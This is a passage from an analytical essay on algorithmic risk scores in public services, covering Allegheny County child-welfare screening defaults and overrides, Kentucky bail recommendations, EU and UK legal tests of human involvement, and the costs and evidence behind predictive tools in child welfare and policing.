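Senior and junior screeners in Allegheny County responded differently to the same score, but they all worked under the same rules. Some researchers think such rules matter more than individual workers' opinions of a tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted a reoffending tool, stresses that organisations strongly influence whether professionals follow an algorithm. If that is right, an agency could change how closely staff follow a score without improving the model or persuading anyone to trust it.

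The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a scale of how much an algorithm controls a decision. At one end, people decide without any algorithm. Further along, they see a prediction, then a prediction with a recommendation, and at the far end a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. A single tool can be partly advisory and partly binding. Spanish police, for example, may raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it.

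### A score of 18 in Allegheny County

In the first version of the Allegheny tool, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal marked a referral for automatic investigation. The county's earlier web page called this the threshold for a "mandatory" screen-in, but the name was misleading because supervisors could close the referral anyway and often did. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed the label in 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode it in the other 39 percent. The department's later research summary put overrides at about a quarter. The two figures may cover different periods or count cases differently.

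The second version, introduced in November 2018, had more elaborate defaults, which Vaithianathan and colleagues call "nudges". If the highest score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screen shows "High-Risk Protocol", and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default and justifies this in writing. The protocol applied to 24 percent of referrals. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen recommends closing the referral, which applied to 4 percent. For the other 72 percent, staff saw the score without a recommendation.

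The defaults make it easier to investigate a referral than to close it. Staff need a supervisor's special approval to close a referral with a high-risk label but, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, not to investigate a family with a low-risk label. The label also hides the score, so a supervisor who wants to override only the weakest high-risk labels can't tell an 18 from a 20, although the model estimates more danger at 20.

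### Did the rule change decisions?

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children referred before the county had any tool with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and nearly all of the rise came from children with the high-risk label. They warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it, or say what would have happened without the pandemic.

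Rittenhouse and colleagues found a similar concentration at the top of the scale. Among the highest-scoring referrals, staff closed fewer cases in which a child soon entered foster care, but they also opened more investigations that were not followed by a foster placement. Such investigations became less common among lower-scoring referrals. A rule that pushes staff to investigate the highest-scoring referrals would produce the first pattern, but it wouldn't explain the decline among lower-scoring ones.

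When the software fault wrongly removed the mandatory label from some referrals, staff still investigated them about as often as those that kept it. If the label had caused most of the change in those years, staff should have investigated families without it clearly less often. The families' records or the county's other reforms may therefore explain part of the change that Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to the rule.

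One of those reforms had nothing to do with scores. The county used to require a home visit to any household with a child under 7 before deciding whether to open a formal investigation. When it launched the tool, it limited this requirement to households with a child under 4. Children aged 4 to 6 then became slightly more likely to be referred again after staff closed their referrals, while the rate for closed referrals overall stayed the same. Comparisons of decisions before and after the launch need to account for rule changes like this one.

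A comparison at the threshold avoids most of these problems. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the threshold at which the county investigates by default with children just below it. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the referral, whatever their sex, race or age. One of their parents was also more likely to go to jail. The researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation rather than to removal from home or a parent's arrest.

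This is the best evidence that the default affects what happens to families. Some of the extra preventive care may have happened because investigators told parents to see a doctor. But the increase in care makes it less likely that injuries only seemed to fall because frightened parents stayed away from hospitals. It is harder to judge how jailing parents affects children. The researchers think investigations uncover crime in the home, which may protect a child, but losing a parent to jail may also cause harm that doesn't appear in injury records. The results apply to families near the threshold, so they can't show whether the county should lower it to 15.

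### Colours without a rule

In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, screening teams saw a score from 1 to 20, a risk category from "very low" to "very high" and a colour from green to red. The agency set no default and deliberately didn't say what teams should do in each category. A team might still read red as an instruction to investigate, even if the family's risk was barely higher than that of a family shown in orange.

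Haim and Vaithianathan tested this by comparing referrals on either side of each boundary. The boundaries were at 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 on the model's raw output, so a family at 0.72 appeared as high risk in orange and one at 0.74 as very high risk in red.

Investigations increased at the boundary between high and very high, and so did the share that took the more formal track, which ends in an official finding. Investigations unexpectedly fell at the boundary between very low and low. The other two boundaries had no clear effect.

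The fall is difficult to explain as a response to the display, since a worse category should not reassure a team. It may be chance, which could also have produced the rise at another boundary. The method compared referrals up to 0.10 from each boundary, because narrower bands contained too few. Families at 0.64 and 0.82 are not very similar, so the results depend on how well straight lines describe the decisions on each side. Afternoon teams could not see the colours, so a good check would be to look for the same jumps in their decisions. The red label may have prompted some investigations, but there is little sign so far that colours in general did.

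### Recommendations to Kentucky judges

Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research, explains that before June 2011, Kentucky bail judges saw a score for each defendant's predicted risk of misconduct but got no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation if the score was below a fixed cut-off. Because judges had the score both before and after, a researcher can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

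Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. This increase is relative, so if judges would have been lenient with 50 of 100 such defendants without the recommendation, they would have been lenient with 65 to 70 with it.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could point to official advice if someone they released committed a crime. In the current summary, Albright describes the effect more broadly, as a change in the consequences of certain decisions. On this account, the recommendation could have changed judges' decisions without increasing their trust in the algorithm. That may help explain why a recommendation can change decisions, while short explanations made no clear difference to Dutch police officers'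 trust.

Judges nevertheless ignored the advice most of the time when it would have changed their decision. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 points. This is consistent with Albright's finding, because Albright measured the effect in cases near the cut-off, while the 4-point rise covers everyone below it and may reflect other changes.

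### How much individuals still matter

People working under the same rule still differed, as Allegheny County's junior and senior screeners did. The county's first evaluation looked at 11 screeners who had handled many referrals before and after the launch, and found no sign that their decisions had become more consistent. With so few people, it could have detected only a very large change.

Kentucky's judges also varied in how they responded to the default of releasing low-risk defendants. Cheng and Chouldechova cite an earlier version of Albright's study, in which judges in counties with a larger white population were more receptive to it. Judges also overrode the lenient default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. As a result, racial disparities grew even though the policy recommended the same treatment for both groups. In Allegheny County,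 by contrast, racial gaps narrowed most among the referrals with a default. A default's effect on racial disparities therefore depends on whom staff exempt from it.

A score can also change decisions without such a rule. In the 14-month Northampton County trial described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, supervisors kept their discretion over 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score still changed decisions for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced new maltreatment referrals.

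Rules and recommendations can change how often staff follow a score, sometimes by a lot for cases near a threshold. Some researchers make a stronger claim than the evidence supports. No study has varied both the rules and the staff, so nobody can say which matters more overall.

### The adherence dilemma

Haim and Vaithianathan think agencies face a dilemma. If staff can use a score as they please, its effect may fade, as it seemed to after the first months in the county they studied. If the agency enforces the score through a policy, staff have less room to use what they know about the case.

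The dilemma exists only if fading is a problem. If staff have learned from the score, the benefit will last and the agency needs no stronger rule. An agency could test this by hiding the score for a random share of new cases after a year or two. If decisions in those cases were as good as in the others, there would be little reason to force staff to follow the score.

The researchers propose a compromise similar to Allegheny County's rule. The county would presume that every referral rated high or very high needs an investigation, and a team that disagreed would have to give its reasons. The researchers argue that this would increase reliance on the scores while leaving the decision with people. They also think automation bias is less of a danger in this county than elsewhere, because a group discusses every referral.

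The presumption would apply to about 35 percent of referrals, based on the share rated high or very high in the researchers' comparison of morning and afternoon meetings. Their regression results imply that teams investigated only about 40 percent of these referrals. If teams always followed the presumption, the county would investigate roughly 21 more of every 100 referrals, on top of the 42 it already investigates. If they followed it as often as Allegheny's staff followed the mandatory label, the increase would be about 7.

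The county could make room by closing more of the referrals rated very low, since the same results imply that teams investigated over half of them. But the score leaves out the current allegation, which may be why teams investigated. For the same reason, a team can't use the score to judge whether a report meets the legal standard for an investigation, as Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge. A team would have to override the presumption whenever a report about a high-scoring family fell short of that standard, and the written reasons could soon turn into a stock phrase.

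Written explanations let a manager see whether staff have good reasons for overriding the score, and they could reveal a flaw in the model, such as the weight it gives to a father who no longer has contact with the child. In Allegheny County, however, staff who used their explanations to point out flaws came to feel that objecting was useless. The benefit depends on whether someone who can change the tool reads the explanations.

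A presumption also makes disagreement more work than agreement. Suppose a team has 15 minutes for a referral, about the average in this county. It can accept the presumption immediately, or spend five of them writing a justification that a manager may read if the child later comes to harm. Some teams will investigate to avoid the writing and the blame, and the agency will record this as trust in the score. The agency could remove that incentive by asking for a sentence of reasons whichever way the team decides, though this would add a little time to every case.

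The case for a presumption that high-scoring families should be investigated is strongest where researchers have shown that those investigations help the children, as the threshold study did in Allegheny County. It is weaker in a county that has shown only that its score predicts removals. In the Colorado trial, teams that could see the scores seemed to find most of the endangered children without a mandate.

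### Three legal tests of human involvement

Courts and legislators also have to decide when a score counts as a decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone credit after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because companies could otherwise avoid the law by dividing the work between them.

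If a European child protection agency copied Allegheny County's threshold, the legal outcome would depend on how strongly staff drew on the score, since an investigation would probably count as a significant effect on the family. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If supervisors closed 39 percent of the referrals that the software marked for investigation, the agency could argue that its staff were making the decisions. That argument would be much harder to make if they overrode the software as rarely as the Polish job counsellors, who changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. But a court that looked only at such rates could wrongly conclude that the score had influenced staff who merely agreed with it.

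The EU AI Act classes a range of police tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, though critics say its exceptions for law enforcement are broad (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*). Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and can disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of.

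The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is what VioGén does. Spain could argue that VioGén falls outside the Act because it doesn't use machine learning. If the Act applies, the rule that officers can't lower a risk level is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement that they be able to reverse an output. Spain could reply that the article requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that the restriction protects women from officers who take violence too lightly. Article 14 would help less where officers are free to raise a level but have no time to question it.

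These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

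Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A parallel version for the police covers decisions with a seriously adverse effect.

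At the English police force that scores every suspect in its database, officers took a woman off a most-wanted list after reading her files and learning that nobody had charged her. Their involvement was plainly meaningful because they had the relevant evidence and the power to change the result, and they used both. If an officer had instead approved every name above a certain score without opening a file, the force would struggle to pass the test, even with that officer's signature on the list. Most cases will fall between these two. For example, an officer might read each file for 30 seconds and almost never remove a name. The Act sets no minimum time or override rate.

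Outsiders would find this hard to check. Jorgensen and colleagues report that UK police forces don't have to publish records of the algorithms they use, and that only two such records had appeared by 2025. The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers in Allegheny County aren't allowed to know the scores. A parent in that position can't tell whether a supervisor weighed the teacher's account or accepted the default, and so has little basis for challenging the decision.

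## Are complex predictive systems worth building?

An agency that is thinking of buying a risk score can start by estimating how many decisions it would improve:

net better decisions = cases × share of decisions changed × (share changed for the better − share changed for the worse)

Suppose a county handles 1,000 referrals a year, and staff change 50 of their decisions, or 5 percent, after seeing the score. If 60 percent of those changes are for the better and the rest are for the worse, 30 decisions improve and 20 get worse, a net gain of 10. A better model, or staff who can tell when the score is wrong, might raise the 60 percent to 70, which would double the net gain to 20. A rule that made staff follow the score more often could also double it, by changing 10 percent of decisions instead of 5.

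Such a rule is risky if the agency doesn't know whether the changes are improvements. If 45 percent of the changes are improvements, changing 50 decisions leaves the county 5 decisions worse off, and changing 100 leaves it 10 worse off. Most agencies don't know how many decisions the score changes or how many of those changes are improvements.

The formula gives all changes equal weight, though missing a child in danger is usually worse than making a needless visit. A better decision also helps only if something useful follows it. If an investigator finds that a mother needs drug treatment but the waiting list is six months long, the county was right to investigate, but the child may be no safer. To judge whether a system is worth its price, an agency would have to multiply the net number of better decisions by the average benefit of each, then subtract the costs.

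### What a more complex model adds

The team that built the Colorado tool considered random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and can find patterns that a weighted sum of risk factors misses. According to Grimon and Mills, the team chose logistic regression with LASSO instead because of runtime. The resulting model calculates a weighted sum of risk factors and converts it into a probability.

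The Colorado model had several hundred inputs available, but most of its predictive power came from the past contact that the child and the rest of the household had had with child welfare services. Its AUC was 76 percent, the same as that of Version 2 of Allegheny County's tool, which also used jail, probation and behavioural health records. This shows that a county can reach similar accuracy without those extra records. It doesn't prove that they are useless in Allegheny, because the Colorado developers had more cases to learn from, about 500,000 child-referrals from across the state, and the two counties' families differ.

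*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) directly compares a simple and a complex model in employment services. Both models used the records of about 275,000 German jobseekers to predict who would be out of work longest. The complex model combined many decision trees, while the simple one was a single tree four levels deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The simple model was between 1 and 8 percent less effective at finding the people most at risk, depending on how many people the employment office could screen. A caseworker could follow the single tree from top to bottom, whereas Allegheny's screeners had to guess why a score was high.

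Even a real gain in accuracy can have little effect on decisions about families. Suppose a county scores 1,000 families a year, and a complex model puts 50 of them on the other side of the cut-off from a simple one. If the score settles the decision in one in ten of those cases, switching to the complex model changes five decisions. If three change for the better and two for the worse, the county makes a net gain of one good decision a year.

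Grimon and Mills also estimated how much perfect prediction could achieve in Colorado, using a hypothetical rule that sent investigators to the 30 percent of children who would later suffer the most harm. This rule beat staff who had the score only if an investigation reduced a child's harm by more than half a standard deviation, which is slightly more than the gap between children placed in foster care and the rest. If investigations help less than that, even a perfect forecast would add little, and the county would do better to improve what happens during and after the visit.

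### Machine learning and the English police questionnaire

The English police data show more clearly what machine learning can add, because researchers could compare officers, a simple model and a complex one on the same cases. Grogger and colleagues used about 165,000 domestic abuse calls in Greater Manchester to try to predict whether, within a year, the same couple would be involved in another reported incident that caused injury or included a sexual offence. This happened after 11.8 percent of calls.

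The officers' risk grades were correct in 82.3 percent of cases. Predicting no further violence in every case would have been correct 88.2 percent of the time, but would have missed every victim who was attacked again. Grogger and colleagues therefore trained their models to give a missed attack about ten times the weight of a false alarm. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, using the officers' DASH questionnaires, two years of police records on the couple, or both.

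The table shows how often serious violence followed in the cases that each model had cleared. Serious violence followed in 11.5 percent of the cases that officers had not graded as high risk.

| Information used | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and officer's grade | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Police records | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Both | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The choice of method made little difference, and on the questionnaire data the simpler model did slightly better. Switching from the questionnaire to police records improved predictions more. Officers question victims at a stressful moment, and some answers are wrong. Grogger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about half of the "no" answers to a question about the abuser's past trouble with the police were incorrect. A force with accurate records can look this up instead of asking the victim.

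The models flagged far more people than the officers did, so their results are hard to compare directly. The published figures imply that the random forest trained on the questionnaire flagged about half of all calls, while officers graded 8.5 percent as high risk. The model missed 634 of roughly 1,900 violent repeats in the test data, and the officers missed 1,702. When Grogger and colleagues limited the models to about as many flags as the officers had used, serious violence followed in about 11 percent of the cases the models did not flag. That would mean roughly 70 fewer missed attacks than under the officers' grading, a much smaller improvement.

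However, about 16 percent of the flagged cases led to serious violence on both the model's longer list and the officers' short one. A force with enough staff could therefore use the model to offer protection to six times as many victims without lowering the share who turned out to need it.

### Spending on prediction or on more help

That condition is central to one argument against investing in better models. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares two ways to spend a budget. An agency can improve its predictions so that help goes to the people who would gain most, or it can keep the model it has and help more people. The comparison uses a quantity called the prediction-access ratio:

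prediction-access ratio = gain from a small expansion of access / gain from a small improvement in prediction

In the simplest version of the model, where the benefits of help follow a bell curve and places are very scarce, the ratio is about γ/α. α is the share of people the agency can help, and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the model explains. Suppose a support programme has places for 5 percent of families and its model explains 4 percent of the variation in how much they would gain. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2/0.05, or 4. The agency should add places unless that costs more than four times as much as an equal increase in γ.

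The German study found a similar pattern in real data. When the model selected 10 percent of jobseekers, it identified 28 percent of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, and selecting 25 percent raised that share to 56 percent. No plausible change of method came close to doubling the number identified. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that prediction matters most when an agency has no useful model, and again near perfection, which few agencies ever get close to.

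Perdomo says that the results apply to goods such as vaccines or tutoring, not to interventions that can do harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues likewise assume that selecting someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption fits the support services that English police offer to victims of abuse, but not a child welfare investigation, which can frighten a family and may end in a child's removal. A county that investigated twice as many families would catch more abuse but also put many more families through a needless investigation. One purpose of good prediction is to spare those families, so the case for expanding capacity rather than improving prediction is weaker here.

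Scarcity also affects fairness. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when an agency serves the highest-ranked people first, relative gaps between groups can grow as places run out. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families, and the top risk band holds 60 from the first group and 20 from the second. If the agency can serve everybody, the groups fare equally. If it has only 80 places, families in the first group are three times as likely to get one. If those places are investigations rather than services, the first group bears more of the burden. A fairer model might change who is in the top band, but it would not remove the effect of having too few places.

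### Whether developers should have to prove their case

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that agencies should presume predictive optimization illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. They define it as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Two of the researchers, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, give the example of choosing whom to investigate for child maltreatment. The team found 47 real applications in 387 news articles, competition descriptions and reports.

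Wang and colleagues think these systems share flaws that better engineering can't easily fix. One is that an accurate prediction doesn't show which action would help. Another is that developers often predict a convenient substitute for what the agency cares about. Allegheny's tool has both flaws, since it predicts a child's removal from home rather than harm to the child or the benefit of a visit.

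Part of their criticism concerns vendors who promise to eliminate human discretion. The child welfare agencies make no such promise, and staff who keep their discretion can make up for some of a model's flaws. But this defence depends on evidence that staff do so, and an agency without that evidence is in much the same position as a vendor with an untested product.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compares its tool with the realistic alternatives instead of an ideal standard. The department says that before it had the tool, staff investigated almost half of the referrals the tool would have rated lowest risk. Many other agencies use questionnaires, which have to be short and so leave out useful information.

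The department's review cites a comparison in California between a model like Allegheny's and the Structured Decision Making questionnaire. Researchers looked at the 7 percent of children that the model rated as highest risk and an equally large group that the questionnaire rated highest. In the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care and 29.5 percent had three or more further referrals. In the questionnaire's group, the figures were 50.3 and 12.7 percent. The two people who led the development of Allegheny's tool took part in this research, and a model built to predict what an agency does has an advantage when it is tested on that agency's own records. Still, the gaps are large and appear in several outcomes.

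Like the Manchester results, this supports automated use of records over forms completed by hand. It doesn't show that the automated model has to be complex, or that it makes children safer. In April 2024, nearly eight years after the launch, the department still listed the tool's effect on child safety among the questions it planned to study.

Wang and colleagues are right about who should have to provide the evidence, and the Colorado trial shows that a developer and an agency can provide it. The trial's main result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, but few other tools of this kind have been tested as rigorously.

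### What the Colorado tool cost

The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years and about $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Grimon and Mills compare this with the public money it may have saved. They assume that access to the score spared about 20 children from maltreatment, and they use an estimate that each maltreated child costs the government at least $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care. The savings come to $1.25 million. They measure the return by dividing the benefit to families by the net cost to the government, and they count it as infinite because the estimated savings exceed the cost of the tool.

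The result is less certain than "infinite" suggests. The figure of 20 children comes from the unregistered analysis of the worst one percent of hospital harm. Many children in the trial had probably suffered maltreatment already, so preventing further harm would save only part of the $62,500. Grimon and Mills point out that a quarter of the estimated savings would still cover the cost. At the full $62,500 each, that means sparing five children.

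The formula for better decisions gives a more cautious estimate. If a county makes 10 net better decisions a year and one in ten spares a child from maltreatment, it would save $62,500 a year, or $47,500 after maintenance, and recover the $280,000 cost in about six years. With 20 net better decisions a year, it would take about two and a half years. Smaller counties would take longer to recover the cost, because much of it doesn't depend on the number of referrals.

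Some of the parents, lawyers and social workers whom Stapleton and colleagues interviewed thought agencies should give the money to families instead. Spread over the 2,832 referrals in the Colorado trial, $280,000 comes to about $99 each. That would help a family through a bad week but would be unlikely to prevent abuse. The money could do more if the county gave it to a few families or used it to hire an investigator for a couple of years, but nobody has compared those uses with the tool.

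A score can also save staff time. The Allegheny review cites Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman's evaluation of a similar tool in Colorado, which estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, or 45 seconds of a 15-minute discussion.

### The 2026 federal grants

In May 2026, the US Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million in grants for more of these systems, an average of $600,000 for each of the ten winners. That is more than twice what the Colorado tool cost over two years, so the winners should have money left for evaluation.

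One aim of the grants is to steer low-risk families away from the system. It is hard for an agency to tell whether it is doing this correctly, because it doesn't learn what an investigation would have found in the cases it closes without investigating. To check, the agency needs outside information, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used.

Individually, most of the ten projects will probably be too small to detect an effect on children, since a trial with 4,681 children could barely detect one. If each agency withheld the score for a random share of families and recorded the same outcomes, researchers could pool the results and learn much more. They could also test a simple model against a complex one, which neither Colorado nor Allegheny County has done with live decisions.

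### Patrols in Philadelphia and forecasts in Plainfield

A disappointing result can mean that the predictions were poor, that people used them poorly, or both. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) helps to separate these explanations because police in different districts used the same software in different ways. It randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups. In the first, officers heard at roll call which map squares the software had predicted were at risk of crime. In the second, a marked car patrolled those squares, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The fourth group had no access to the predictions.

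In the districts with marked cars, the areas in and around the squares had 31 percent fewer crimes than expected during the three months devoted to property crime, and 40 percent fewer shifts there had a property crime in the eight hours after the patrols ended. Neither result was statistically significant. Neither telling officers about the squares nor using unmarked cars had a clear effect, and none of the approaches reduced violent crime. If the marked-car result is real, the forecast was useful only when officers visibly patrolled the squares.

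Even then the benefit was small, because few crimes occurred in such small squares. In the five districts without access to the software, an average of about 14 property crimes per district occurred in the predicted squares over the three months. A 31 percent cut would prevent about four per district, or about one for every 20 shifts the car worked. The police department spent no extra money, but each car and its crew were unavailable for other calls.

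The predictions were better than chance, since the predicted areas covered about 7 percent of those five districts and contained about 14 percent of their property crimes. The software could have done better without the trial's rules, which made it choose three squares in every district, including quiet ones, and vary its choices so that officers wouldn't get bored. On about 40 percent of days, a district had no property crime during the shift, so no forecast could have been right. The trial can't show whether the software added anything to a visible patrol, because Ratcliffe and colleagues did not send marked cars to places chosen from an ordinary crime map.

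In Plainfield, New Jersey, crime forecasts seem to have been inaccurate and little used. R Street reports that almost none of about 23,600 predictions by Geolitica, the company formerly called PredPol, matched a reported crime. The news site The Markup, which did the analysis in 2023, put the success rate below half a percent. A police captain told its reporters that he didn't think the department had used the software much, if at all.

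At a success rate of half a percent, officers would find nothing on 199 of every 200 visits, so the forecasts would do little to help a department decide where to send a patrol car. The low rate doesn't prove the forecasts were worse than guessing, because crime is so rare in any one small square.

Other tests of crime forecasting show no clear advantage for complex systems. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime from a model the police department had built itself. R Street finds stronger evidence for risk terrain modelling, which produces maps of local features that anyone can inspect. But in the successful projects, police and city agencies also took action at the places they identified, which may explain much of the success.

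### Chicago's list and Illinois's alerts

Chicago's Strategic Subject List shows that a predictive system can fail because of how people use it. The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version, which named 426 people, and found that being on the list made them more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. A list that officers use mainly to find suspects can't be expected to protect the people on it, and RAND reported that police commanders had received little practical direction about what to do with the names.

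The city's inspector general called the scores unreliable and criticised staff training and the controls on who could see the list. By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention, according to R Street. In a city of about 2.7 million, that is roughly one resident in ten, far too many for officers to offer each one help.

Focused deterrence programmes start from the same idea, that a small number of people are involved in much of the serious violence. Police and community groups contact those people, warn them about the consequences of further violence and offer them services. R Street cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most of these programmes reduced violence. These results suggest that Chicago might have done better with the same list and a plan for helping the people on it, though they don't show that its scores would have picked the right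 people.

Illinois's child welfare agency used a system called Rapid Safety Feedback, from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology, to search case records for children at risk of death or serious injury. In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that the system had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, and 369 children a probability of 100 percent. Meanwhile, children whom the system had not flagged as being in serious danger died. The agency's director ended the programme, saying that it wasn't predicting the bad cases.

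If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years, which no caseworker could have believed. Caseworkers who receive thousands of near-certain warnings can't tell which ones to act on, and an Eckerd spokesman conceded that the wording of the alerts was confusing. Inflated probabilities can still rank children in the right order, but the missed deaths suggest that the ranking was poor too. The contracts cost $366,000, more than the Colorado tool cost over two years. Better training for caseworkers would not have fixed this system, though it might have improved Chicago's.

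### If the model could read the call notes

Developers could make child welfare models more accurate by including what the caller said in their input. The Colorado model couldn't use this information, because the text of incoming referrals never reached the state servers where it ran. The county also chose to limit the model to historical data. Grimon and Mills think this limit may have been essential to the trial's success, because workers knew that they had information the model lacked and that nobody else would weigh it.

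Suppose screeners disagree with a history-based score on 100 referrals, and are right in 40 because of something the caller said. A new model that uses what callers say gets 30 of those 40 right. If nothing else changes, 70 disagreements remain, and the screeners are right in only 10. Screeners who keep overriding the score as readily as before will usually be wrong. The better score would therefore give the county less reason to let staff override it.

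Losing the screener's advantage wouldn't matter if children were safer, since the system's purpose is to protect them. But the agency would need to tell staff which evidence the model had already used, so that they didn't count it twice.

Screeners would still have some advantage over a model that reads their notes, because they can ask the caller another question, while the model has only what they wrote down. Using the notes would also make it easier to manipulate the score, which automated scoring had largely prevented. If staff learned that certain words raised the score, they could choose their words to get the result they wanted, as some social workers do with questionnaires.

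Researchers have begun to test language models on other child welfare records. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know whether families were staying in the system for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model that could run on local computers, to find notes about each family's progress towards its agreed goals. The model could help show whether a case was moving forward, but it missed developments that took a social worker's training to recognise, and these were what practitioners most wanted help with. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024 and newer models are far more capable, so they may not have the same limitation.

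An agency could also use a language model to summarise a family's file without scoring the family. If the Colorado score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, a good summary might do the same while showing which facts it relied on. But a summary could leave out an important fact or invent one, and busy staff might not check. A trial could give some teams a score, some a summary and some neither. If the summary protected children as well as the score did, agencies would have little reason to build the predictive model.
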